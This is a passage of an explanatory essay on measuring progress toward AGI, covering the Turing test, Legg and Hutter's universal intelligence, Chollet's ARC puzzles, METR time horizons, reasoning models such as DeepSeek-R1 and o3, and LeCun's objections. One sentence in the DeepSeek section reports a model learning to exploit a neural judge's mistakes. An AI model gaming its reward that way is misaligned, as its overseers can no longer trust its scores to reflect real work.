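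He described a series of shocks over some twenty years, starting with Deep Blue and continuing through Go and machine translation. He had told a group of Google engineers years earlier that he was terrified, so his change of mind began before ChatGPT completed it. The Decoder also reports that he was surprised that signals pass through the networks in only one direction, because he had not believed that deep thinking could come from such a design. His surprise is partly a misunderstanding. Signals run only forward within a single step, but the model then takes its own output as input when it chooses the next token, so a long answer involves a kind of loop.

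Hofstadter, Hinton and Bengio had mainly changed their minds about when AGI might come. All three were also alarmed about its dangers, which is a separate matter from how close it is. Only Hofstadter had been a skeptic of neural networks. Hinton and Bengio had spent their careers building them, so their shift is better evidence about timing than about whether critics of deep learning were being persuaded.

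Most of the critics were not persuaded by GPT-4. Marcus wrote that its strengths and weaknesses were qualitatively the same as those of earlier models. He said it still invented facts, was unreliable and could not plan complex tasks. Alison Gopnik agreed that such systems were powerful, but doubted that they produced text through human-like reasoning or common sense. *AGI Progress Report*, a letter from the online school DeepLearning.AI, called the latest models exciting but far from AGI, and recalled the promises made about IBM's Watson.

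LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 award, also kept his view. His case is the most informative because he had as much reason as Hinton and Bengio to welcome a success for neural networks. He called language models an "off-ramp" on the highway to human-level AI. He could hold this view without denying any of GPT-4's abilities, because his objection was that a system trained mainly on text would not learn how the physical world works. Hinton's argument was about how much such a system already knew and how fast it was improving.

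## The tests and definitions proposed for judging progress

Bubeck and colleagues called GPT-4 an early version of AGI without giving a scale for checking the claim. Researchers have proposed many tests and definitions of machine intelligence since 1950, but according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), no test for AGI has won general acceptance.

### The Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each trying to seem human, then decides which is which. If interrogators can't reliably pick out the person, the machine passes. Turing meant the game to be a broad test, since the interrogator can ask about almost any human activity.

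In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this three-way version with 126 psychology students and 158 people from an online research site. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes. The table shows how often interrogators judged the machine to be the human across 1,023 games.

| System | Chosen as the human |
|---|---|
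| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 (from Meta), playing a character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, no character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no character | 36% |
| ELIZA (1960s) | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no character | 21% |

The character was an introverted 19-year-old who liked video games, used some slang, never ended a sentence with a period and mostly answered in fewer than five words. The instructions also told GPT-4.5 not to show wide knowledge of the world, and it won twice as often with them as without them.

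In Jones and Bergen's game, ELIZA, a chatbot built from simple hand-written rules, did about as well as GPT-4o, which is far more capable at almost everything. Some interrogators chose ELIZA because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. A test that can't separate these two systems doesn't measure intelligence, and Jones and Bergen call the game a test of humanlikeness. A perfect imitation of a person would win half the time, so GPT-4.5's 73 percent can't mean that it came closer to being human.

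Interrogators seldom asked questions like those Turing had imagined. They made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. A partner's ignorance of something was one of the better clues that it was human. Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks alone can't explain the result, because the model had to seem more human than a real person in every game it won. But half of the games had eight messages or fewer, which gave the real person little chance to show any ability that a machine lacks. Jones and Bergen suggest that longer games, expert interrogators or prizes for correct answers might make the test harder.

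The pass mark is unclear too. Turing predicted that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. GPT-4.5 met that mark even when it wasn't told to play a character, as interrogators were right 64 percent of the time. Jones and Bergen counted a model as passing only if interrogators did no better than guessing, and GPT-4.5 without the character failed that standard with the students.

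By 2025 the Turing test result gave few people a reason to change their AGI forecasts. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) had already reported that interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54 percent of the time in an easier version of the game, where each interrogator spoke to only one partner.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a measure that didn't depend on resembling a person. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula:

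Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which can be any system that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
- μ is an environment, such as a game, with its own rules for giving rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
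- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

In Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. They chose this weighting to favor agents that prefer simple explanations. For example, an intelligent person asked what follows 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

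Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 10 bits. An agent that earns a reward of 0.9 in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one scores 0.9/2³, or about 0.11. A specialist that earns the full reward of 1 in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one scores 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.001. This is why Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a trivial program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward so far.

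The main drawback is that nobody can calculate Υ. Proving that a program is the shortest description of an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of these run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify which. K also depends on the programming language. For example, changing the language could alter an environment's K by 20 bits and its weight by a factor of about a million, so two agents might swap places in the ranking. Legg and Hutter expected this effect to be small for highly intelligent agents.

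*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) proposes looking for a computable substitute for K. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) attempts a practical version and acknowledges that the original can't be used directly on real agents. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) criticizes the weighting because the simplest problems dominate the total. Under that weighting, the specialist in the example above would still have scored lower even if its specialty had been designing vaccines.

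Legg and Hutter answered the complaint that their definition is impractical by comparing it to the definition of randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all. They argued that it is better to define the idea properly and accept that every test of it will be imperfect. Any fixed benchmark for AGI has the same problem, since developers can train a system to do well on it.

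### Chollet's definition and the ARC puzzles

Legg and Hutter admitted that a person might not score especially high on their scale. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, thought this was a reason to abandon a single scale for all possible minds. He argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is always relative to some range of tasks, and that researchers interested in AGI should use the range people can learn.

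He also objected to measuring skill. Developers can buy almost any level of skill at one task with enough built-in knowledge, as in Deep Blue, or enough practice, as with DeepMind's Atari agent. Chollet defined intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the averaging and a weight for each task's importance, his formula is

intelligence = skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

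Generalization difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the final test differs from the practice. Priors are the relevant knowledge that the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. In an invented example, two systems reach a skill of 1 on a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and each starts with priors of 0.1. The first needs 0.15 units of experience and scores 0.5/(0.1 + 0.15), or 2. The second needs 0.9 units and scores 0.5/(0.1 + 0.9), or 0.5. By this measure, the first system is four times as intelligent as the second, although both reach the same skill.

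The formula also clarifies the dispute over Frostbite. The Atari agent practiced far more than the people did, but the people started with more knowledge, which Chollet's denominator also includes. Comparing practice times alone therefore exaggerates the difference in intelligence.

Chollet's exact definitions of difficulty, priors and experience again use the length of the shortest program, so nobody can calculate them either. As a practical substitute, he designed a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, later renamed ARC-AGI-1. It contains 1,000 tasks, 600 of them for evaluation, including 200 that he kept private. Each task gives usually about three pairs of colored grids in which the same hidden rule turns the input into the output. The test taker must work out the rule and, within three attempts, draw the output for a new input with every square correct.

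In one of Chollet's tasks, a red object moves toward a blue one until they touch. This invented version uses a single row of squares, with R for red, B for blue and a dot for an empty square.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | `R R . . . B` | `. . . R R B` |
| Example 2 | `B . . R . .` | `B R . . . .` |
| Example 3 | `. R . . B B` | `. . . R B B` |
| Test | `B B . . . R R R` | ? |

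"Move red to the right" fits the first and third examples but fails on the second. "Move red two squares toward blue" fits the second and third but not the first, where red moves three. "Move red toward blue until they touch" fits all of them and gives `B B R R R . . .` as the answer. Most people see this immediately, because they already think in terms of objects that move and collide. Chollet designed the puzzles to require only this kind of knowledge, which psychologists believe is inborn or nearly so. It covers objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry, but not language.

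Each task was solvable by at least one of three people with high IQs, but Chollet knew of no machine-learning method that could make headway on the set. He speculated that a program as good as people at these puzzles could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. But he warned that this might be entirely wrong, like the hope in 1973 that progress in chess would lead to broad abilities. He also acknowledged, among other weaknesses, that nobody had shown that success at the puzzles predicts success at anything else, and that the set might contain shortcuts he hadn't noticed.

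Chollet wrote that researchers should not use such a test on systems with more prior knowledge than the test assumes. A language model trained on much of the web has far more, so a high score could reflect either efficient learning or a huge store of patterns that happen to help.

ARC-AGI-2 appeared in 2025, a few months after OpenAI's o3 did well on the first set. It kept the grids but used harder puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), from the foundation that now runs the benchmark, calls this the first major change of format since 2019 and lists the new abilities it requires, including exploration, planning and memory. According to *Schema* (2026), ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 others, played on 64-by-64 grids, and players have to discover both the rules and the goal by trial and error.

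The new format can measure learning efficiency more directly, by counting actions. *VISTA* (2026) gives the official score for a completed level as

the smaller of 1.15 and (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is roughly the median for people who completed the level on their first encounter with the game. An unfinished level scores 0. In the example from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a system that takes 100 actions where people need 10 gets 1 percent. Later levels also count for more. In a game of five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A system that finishes only the first three, with twice as many actions as people, scores 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 10 percent.

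These choices affect the results considerably. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) notes that in April 2026 the organizers changed the human baseline from the second-best player to the median and revised fifteen of the games, so scores from before and after can't be compared directly. The formula penalizes a system for its actions in the game but not for anything it learned in training, so the denominator omits most of a language model's priors and experience. When GPT-6 Astra came close to the maximum score under one test setup in September 2026, the foundation cautioned that a top score would not prove AGI, according to the AGI Society.

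*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that efficient learning is all there is to intelligence, but accepts that it is one way of showing intelligence. A machine that could do every job after enormous amounts of training would not be very intelligent by Chollet's definition, but it would be AGI by most of the other definitions.

### Levels and percentages

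DeepMind's 2023 paper on levels of AGI, by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues including Shane Legg, sorts systems on a grid by performance and generality instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. It compares a system's performance with that of adults who have the relevant skill, and classes its generality as narrow or general. The paper gives examples for most of the cells.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
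|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | at least the median skilled adult | Watson | none yet |
| 3. Expert | at least the top tenth | image generators | none yet |
| 4. Virtuoso | at least the top hundredth | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5. Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | none yet |

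The grid places AlphaFold at the top of the narrow column, which explains how it could win a Nobel Prize without coming near AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) identifies the "Competent" level of the general column as the closest to what most people had meant by AGI. However, the grid doesn't include a list of tasks or specify exactly how many a system must perform well to qualify as general, so two researchers could place the same model on different levels by choosing different tasks. The levels are also broad, so a model could improve enormously without leaving "Emerging".

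*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this standard into ten abilities, taken from a leading theory of human intelligence that psychologists developed from a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and the tests resemble those psychologists give to people.

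| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models scored zero for storing memories, so neither could meet someone on Monday and recall the name on Tuesday. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers disguise this gap by letting a model reread long documents or search a database, which doesn't help it learn from weeks of experience.

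The paper's 33 authors include Gary Marcus, who had said that GPT-4's strengths and weaknesses were much the same as those of earlier models, and Yoshua Bengio, whom GPT-4 had helped convince that AGI might be near. Marcus thus put his name to a scale on which two years of work on language models had raised the score by 30 points. This is some of the best evidence that a prominent critic accepts that recent progress has brought AI closer to AGI. It doesn't commit him to the view that more of the same work will add the remaining 43 points.

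The total depends heavily on the equal weights, which Hendrycks and colleagues say are only one reasonable choice. Ten of the 30 points came from vision and hearing. Under the same weights, a person born deaf could lose up to 10 points, though few people would call that person less generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticizes the simple average because it lets strength in one ability make up for a complete lack of another. If the ten scores were multiplied instead of added, both models would get 0 because of their missing memory. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend reporting all ten scores, not just the total.

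The framework also describes tasks instead of providing a fixed set of questions, so people have to grade the answers and may disagree. This makes it harder for companies to train for the test, but also harder for others to reproduce the score.

### Economic value and the length of tasks

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economic results instead of mental abilities, requiring it to be highly autonomous and better than people at most economically valuable work. Nils Nilsson, an AI pioneer at Stanford, had proposed a similar "employment test" in 2005, which measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Unlike the charter, which sets a single threshold, his test allows for partial success.

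Economic tests are hard to pass with a trick, because employers notice bad work, but they don't distinguish one general machine from thousands of narrow ones. Around 1900, about 40 percent of American workers farmed. Tractors and harvesters, which are not intelligent, have since taken over most of that labor. Profit is an even worse measure. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had treated AGI as an AI able to generate $100 billion in profit, and respond that the iPhone also earns billions. Economic results can also lag behind what the technology can do, because firms take years to adopt it and the law requires a human for some jobs.

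METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has the AI attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a person and β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so METR calls h the model's 50 percent time horizon. With a horizon of one hour and a β of 1 (both invented), the model would succeed at 80 percent of 15-minute tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks and not how long the AI works on them, which is usually much less.

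METR's "Time Horizon 1.1", published in January 2026, gives GPT-4 a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 one of 214 minutes, which is about six doublings in 29 months. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which means the strongest models have reached the limit of the test.

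The time horizon gives a finer measure of improvement than the DeepMind levels, and people can understand hours more easily than points on a benchmark. But it mainly covers software work, and a model could double its horizon in programming without getting better at, say, negotiation. METR also doesn't specify a horizon that would amount to AGI. A researcher who thinks AGI must handle projects lasting months can use the trend to forecast when AGI will arrive, but only by assuming that the trend continues and that software is representative of other work.

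### GPT-4 by each criterion

The following table applies these criteria to GPT-4.

| Criterion | GPT-4's result | Is it AGI? | Can it show a partial step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | judged human 54% of the time, in the easier version | passes that version | no |
| Universal intelligence | impossible to calculate | no answer | only in theory |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | 0 of 4 points for finding hidden rules, in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests | no | yes |
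| DeepMind's levels | "Emerging", if placed with ChatGPT | not at the usual threshold | yes, in large jumps |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' score | 27 out of 100 | no | yes |
| OpenAI's charter | could not outperform people at most work | no | no |
| Nilsson's employment test | no agreed figure for jobs it could do | unknown | yes |
| METR's time horizon | 3.5 minutes | no threshold set | yes |

(The figure for learning efficiency is a stand-in, since nobody can calculate Chollet's own formula. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the ARC puzzles as part of on-the-spot reasoning, for which GPT-4 got no points at all.)

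The easier Turing test is the only criterion in the table that classifies GPT-4 as AGI. The criteria differ much more on whether it was a step toward AGI. GPT-4 had the broad knowledge and fluency that impressed Hinton, and these account for most of its 27 points. Someone who cares about learning unfamiliar rules, as Chollet does, would see almost no progress in the same model. DeepMind's levels put it in the same cell as the ChatGPT of a few months earlier, so on that scale it wasn't a step either. All the criteria measure what a system can do, so none of them addresses the component sense of a step, which is whether the system's design will be part of AGI.

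Aguilera Briones found a similar split over more recent systems. He tested the claim that these systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many mental tasks against several families of definition. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on psychological tests, levels or learning efficiency. He could not judge it under economic definitions without evidence that the systems were replacing workers. He did all the scoring himself, so another researcher might classify some cases differently.

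Pass-or-fail criteria are the least useful for judging a step toward AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, so a machine that did so at 49 percent of that work would fail, just as one that did so at 1 percent would.

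## Reasoning models and world models, 2024 to 2025

GPT-4 did arithmetic far more accurately when it wrote out the intermediate steps. In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a language model trained to write out its reasoning at length before answering. Such models are called reasoning models, and their results persuaded François Chollet, until then a leading critic of language models, that something important had changed. Yann LeCun was not persuaded and kept arguing for machines that learn to predict the physical world.

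### Training on answers that a program can check

OpenAI kept most of the details of o1 secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar method. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with a model that had only learned to predict text and gave it problems with checkable answers. A program compared the model's final answers to mathematics problems with the correct ones and ran its code on test cases. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right and in the required format, so nobody graded the reasoning itself.

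The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. The training program then gave each attempt a score,

A = (r − average of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

where r is the attempt's own reward. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The program adjusts the weights to make the correct attempts more probable and the wrong ones less. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, there is nothing to tell them apart and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a starting model that already gets some hard problems right.

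Over 10,400 rounds of this training, the model's accuracy on AIME, a difficult American math exam for high school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers became much longer as it began to check its work and try other approaches, and it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often. DeepSeek had not given it worked examples of this behavior, but the web pages it had learned from included a lot of mathematics and some answers written by OpenAI's models, so its reasoning did not come from this training alone. For the finished product, R1, DeepSeek added some worked examples and preference training, partly because the first version tended to mix English and Chinese.

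Like AlphaGo Zero's self-play, the method needs a clear measure of success, such as the winner of a Go game or the correct answer to an exam problem. Essays have no such measure. When Guo and colleagues used a neural network as the judge, the model tended to learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Roitblat objects more generally that people do the hard part of AI's work when they turn a messy problem into a well-structured one. He credits people with the training data and the machine only with adjusting the weights. This is no longer quite right, since reasoning models write many of the solutions they learn from, but people still choose the questions and provide the checker.

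### Why more computation helps

A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, however hard the question is. LeCun has cited this as a reason language models can't really reason. Generating more tokens gets around the limit, because the network does another round of computation for each one and can use the results it has already written. The network may also detect a mistake and start again.

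Generating many answers and choosing among them can also raise a model's accuracy. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems on the 2024 AIME exams and o1 solved 74 percent. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's accuracy to 83 percent, and using a trained scoring function to choose among 1,000 raised it to 93 percent.

Voting selects a model's most common answer, so it works if that answer is right. If o1 gets a problem right 40 percent of the time, voting selects the right answer when the wrong answers are all different, but lowers accuracy when o1 makes the same mistake 50 percent of the time. On a set of graduate-level science questions, voting raised o1's accuracy only from 77.3 to 78.0 percent, presumably because o1 kept repeating the same mistakes. According to Stanford's CS224R course (2026), the gains from voting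 leveled off before 100 samples even on mathematics problems.

*o1 a technical primer*, a post on the Alignment Forum, claimed that trading computation for better answers "removes one of the last hard barriers to AGI". OpenAI's evidence was more modest. Accuracy on AIME rose steadily with the logarithm of computation, so each further gain takes several times as much computation as the last.

### o3 and Chollet's verdict

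Language models had done poorly on Chollet's ARC puzzles for years. GPT-3 scored 0 percent on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024. In December 2024, the organizers tested a preview of o3, the successor to o1, on 100 unpublished puzzles.

| Computation | Samples per puzzle | Score | Estimated cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| 172 times higher | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |

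The costs are later estimates based on the price of a similar model. A person would do a puzzle for about $5.

In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet called o3's result "a genuine breakthrough, marking a qualitative shift in AI capabilities". He had thought that language models stored many small programs and could retrieve one to fit a prompt, but could not combine several into a new one. He now accepted that o3 could do this. He also wrote that everyone's intuitions about AI would need updating, which makes o3 a step in the evidence sense.

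But he added, "I don't think o3 is AGI yet." It still failed some very easy puzzles, and he expected it to score under 30 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

Chollet did not think o3 had refuted him. He argued that no amount of extra computation would have got these results from GPT-4, and speculated that o3 searched through possible lines of reasoning much as AlphaZero searches through moves. *o1 a technical primer* describes o1 differently, as a language model that has learned to explore alternatives in its own text, without a separate search program. If o3 worked that way too, Chollet was right that making models larger was not enough, but he overestimated what else they needed.

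There are also reasons to discount the score. OpenAI had trained o3 on 75 percent of the public training puzzles, and the organizers had not tested a version without that training. Under Chollet's own definition of intelligence, such training counts against a score. A combination of ARC competition programs that used little computing power had reached 81 percent on another hidden set, so a high score didn't require a general system.

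o3 did even worse on ARC-AGI-2 than Chollet had predicted. The version that OpenAI released in April 2025, which was not the one that had set the record, scored about 3 percent. At least two people had solved each of the puzzles. Later models soon improved on this. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 90.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, the latter for less than $12 a puzzle.

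### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models still lacked a general ability to solve problems. They tested the models on four puzzles that get harder as pieces are added, while the rules stay the same. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a spare peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. The other puzzles involved swapping checkers, ferrying people across a river and restacking blocks.

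Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models. The ordinary models did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, the reasoning models were ahead on medium ones, and both scored close to zero on the hardest. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Around that point the reasoning models also started to produce shorter reasoning, although they had not reached their length limit. Giving them the solution procedure did not help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves with ten disks, but only about four in a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. The researchers suggested that its training data contained fewer river crossings.

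Lawsen (2025) soon replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which was written by the AI model Claude Opus. The paper pointed out that the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs of people if the boat holds only three, yet the Apple team had marked models wrong for not solving those cases. Lawsen also argued that the models could solve the Tower of Hanoi but cut their answers short because the list of moves was too long. When he asked them for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials.

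Lawsen was right that some cases of the river puzzle were impossible. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases, but noted that most models had already failed with three pairs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable cases. Gemini reliably solved crossings with 100 pairs and a boat that held four. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where very few sequences of moves work.

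The argument about length is weaker. By Lawsen's own corrected figures, the models had room to write out the moves for about 12 disks, but their accuracy collapsed at seven or eight. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, Gemini still struggled at around eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports no truncated answers in a similar test. The short program is not strong evidence of planning either, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise whose solution is widely available online.

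Gary Marcus welcomed the Apple paper but admitted that many people also fail the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight disks. He argued that AGI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of ordinary computers, which solve the puzzle easily. That standard is stricter than human-level intelligence, so reasoning models could fail it and still be a step toward AGI.

The Apple results include some evidence that reasoning models were an advance over ordinary models. Yang Yue and colleagues had questioned whether reinforcement learning taught models anything new, because ordinary models solved about as many problems when given enough attempts. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple found the same on an older set of mathematics problems. On puzzles of medium difficulty, however, the reasoning models kept their lead even when both kinds used the same amount of computation.

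### The Mathematical Olympiad and GPT-5

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives high school students six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours, and requires full proofs. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental reasoning model had solved five of the six problems. Each model scored 35 points out of 42, the cutoff for a gold medal. The models read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit. A year earlier, DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal level, but experts had first translated the problems into a formal language, and one solution took three days.

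The Olympiad's graders marked DeepMind's proofs, while OpenAI had three former medalists mark its own. The organizers said they couldn't verify how much computation the companies had used or whether people had helped. The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing such results with each other or with the students' scores unless everyone had agreed on the conditions in advance, since a student would also do better with more time or as part of a team that submitted only its best attempt. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and former gold medalist, recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge with his medal, he couldn't have helped the research mathematicians there. Marcus called OpenAI's result impressive, but asked how the company had trained the model and how general its abilities were.

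The result surprised some forecasters who followed the field closely. In 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano had put the chance of an AI reaching gold level by 2025 at 8 percent. The result is also relevant to the main limitation of DeepSeek's method, since nobody can check a written proof just by comparing a final number. OpenAI said it had used general techniques rather than ones designed for the contest. If so, reasoning models can improve at some tasks without simple answers, but OpenAI did not publish enough detail for outsiders to confirm this.

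OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a significant step along the path to AGI, though he said it still could not keep learning after its release. Many users were disappointed. The software that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model broke down on the first day, and people posted maps on which GPT-5 had misspelled state names. Marcus called GPT-5 overdue, overhyped and underwhelming.

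GPT-5 was a large advance over GPT-4, both on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues and in METR's time horizon. But OpenAI had released o1 and o3 in between, so users had already seen much of the improvement. They were also judging GPT-5 against years of speculation about what a model with that name would do. Their disappointment is good evidence that GPT-5 fell short of expectations, but it doesn't reliably show how far AI had come since 2023.

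### LeCun's case against language models

In a lecture at Harvard, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), LeCun explained why he calls language models an "off-ramp". A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and in that time the optic nerves have carried about 10¹⁵ bytes to the brain, some 50 times as much data as a large language model's training text. LeCun argues that most human knowledge is not verbal, and that this is why a teenager can learn to drive in 20 hours of practice and a child can clear the dinner table, while robots struggle with both.

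Comparing bytes exaggerates the difference, because what a person sees usually changes little from one moment to the next. Children who are blind from birth also develop general intelligence, with far less data. The lecture also listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things language models were not good for, but the Olympiad results overtook that point only sixteen months later.

LeCun's best-known argument is mathematical. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

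P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e, the chance of an error at each token, is 0.1 percent, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37 percent of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens only 0.005 percent of the time. LeCun concluded that such models are "doomed" without a major redesign. If the formula described reasoning models, they should become less accurate as they write more, but o1 became more accurate.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that the formula assumes a constant error rate, independent errors and no way to recover from one. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun himself has called independence a strong assumption. Recovery matters even more. Suppose a model goes wrong with probability 0.001 at each token, but once wrong gets back on track with probability 0.01 at each token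 (both figures are invented). Over a long answer, the chance that it is on track settles at

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001) = 91 percent

and stays there, however long the answer gets. DeepSeek's model did something like this when it wrote "wait" and went back over its work. Recovery doesn't help, though, when every token has to be right the first time.

Errors can also make further errors more likely. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) suggests that after producing a wrong digit, a model may continue as if the task required wrong digits. The Apple results are also worse than LeCun's formula predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle nearly every time. If its success rate was 97 percent over those 31 moves, independent errors at a constant rate would give it 78 percent over the 255 moves for eight disks, but its actual accuracy was near zero. The formula thus underestimates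 o1's accuracy in mathematics and overestimates Claude's on the Tower of Hanoi. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) accordingly makes the rate of decline depend on how the tokens in a task are correlated.

Engineers can also prevent errors from building up. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, over a million moves, without a mistake. It split the puzzle into single moves and had the models vote on each. A model that gets one move in 1,000 wrong has practically no chance of making a million correct moves. But if five independent attempts vote on each move, the majority is wrong only about once in 100 million moves, and the chance of a perfect run is 99 percent. This shows that unreliable models can make up a reliable system, though it shows less about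 whether a model can plan, because people decided how to split up the puzzle.

PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that LeCun was still making the argument in September 2025. In a debate described by The Decoder, Adam Brown of Google DeepMind answered that models could now solve Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. LeCun agreed that language models had superhuman knowledge in text form, but said they lacked a fundamental understanding of physical reality. This objection is better than the formula, and solving Olympiad problems doesn't refute it.

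### Predicting the world without predicting every pixel

As an alternative, LeCun proposes a world model, a learned simulation that predicts what will happen next, including the effects of the machine's own actions. He argues that predicting video pixel by pixel is hopeless because nobody could foresee how every leaf on a tree will move. So his joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts only a summary of the scene.

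One network, the encoder, turns the present scene x into a list of numbers, s(x). An encoder does the same for the scene that follows, y. A predictor network P then estimates the second list from the first, and training reduces

error = distance between s(y) and P(s(x), a, z)

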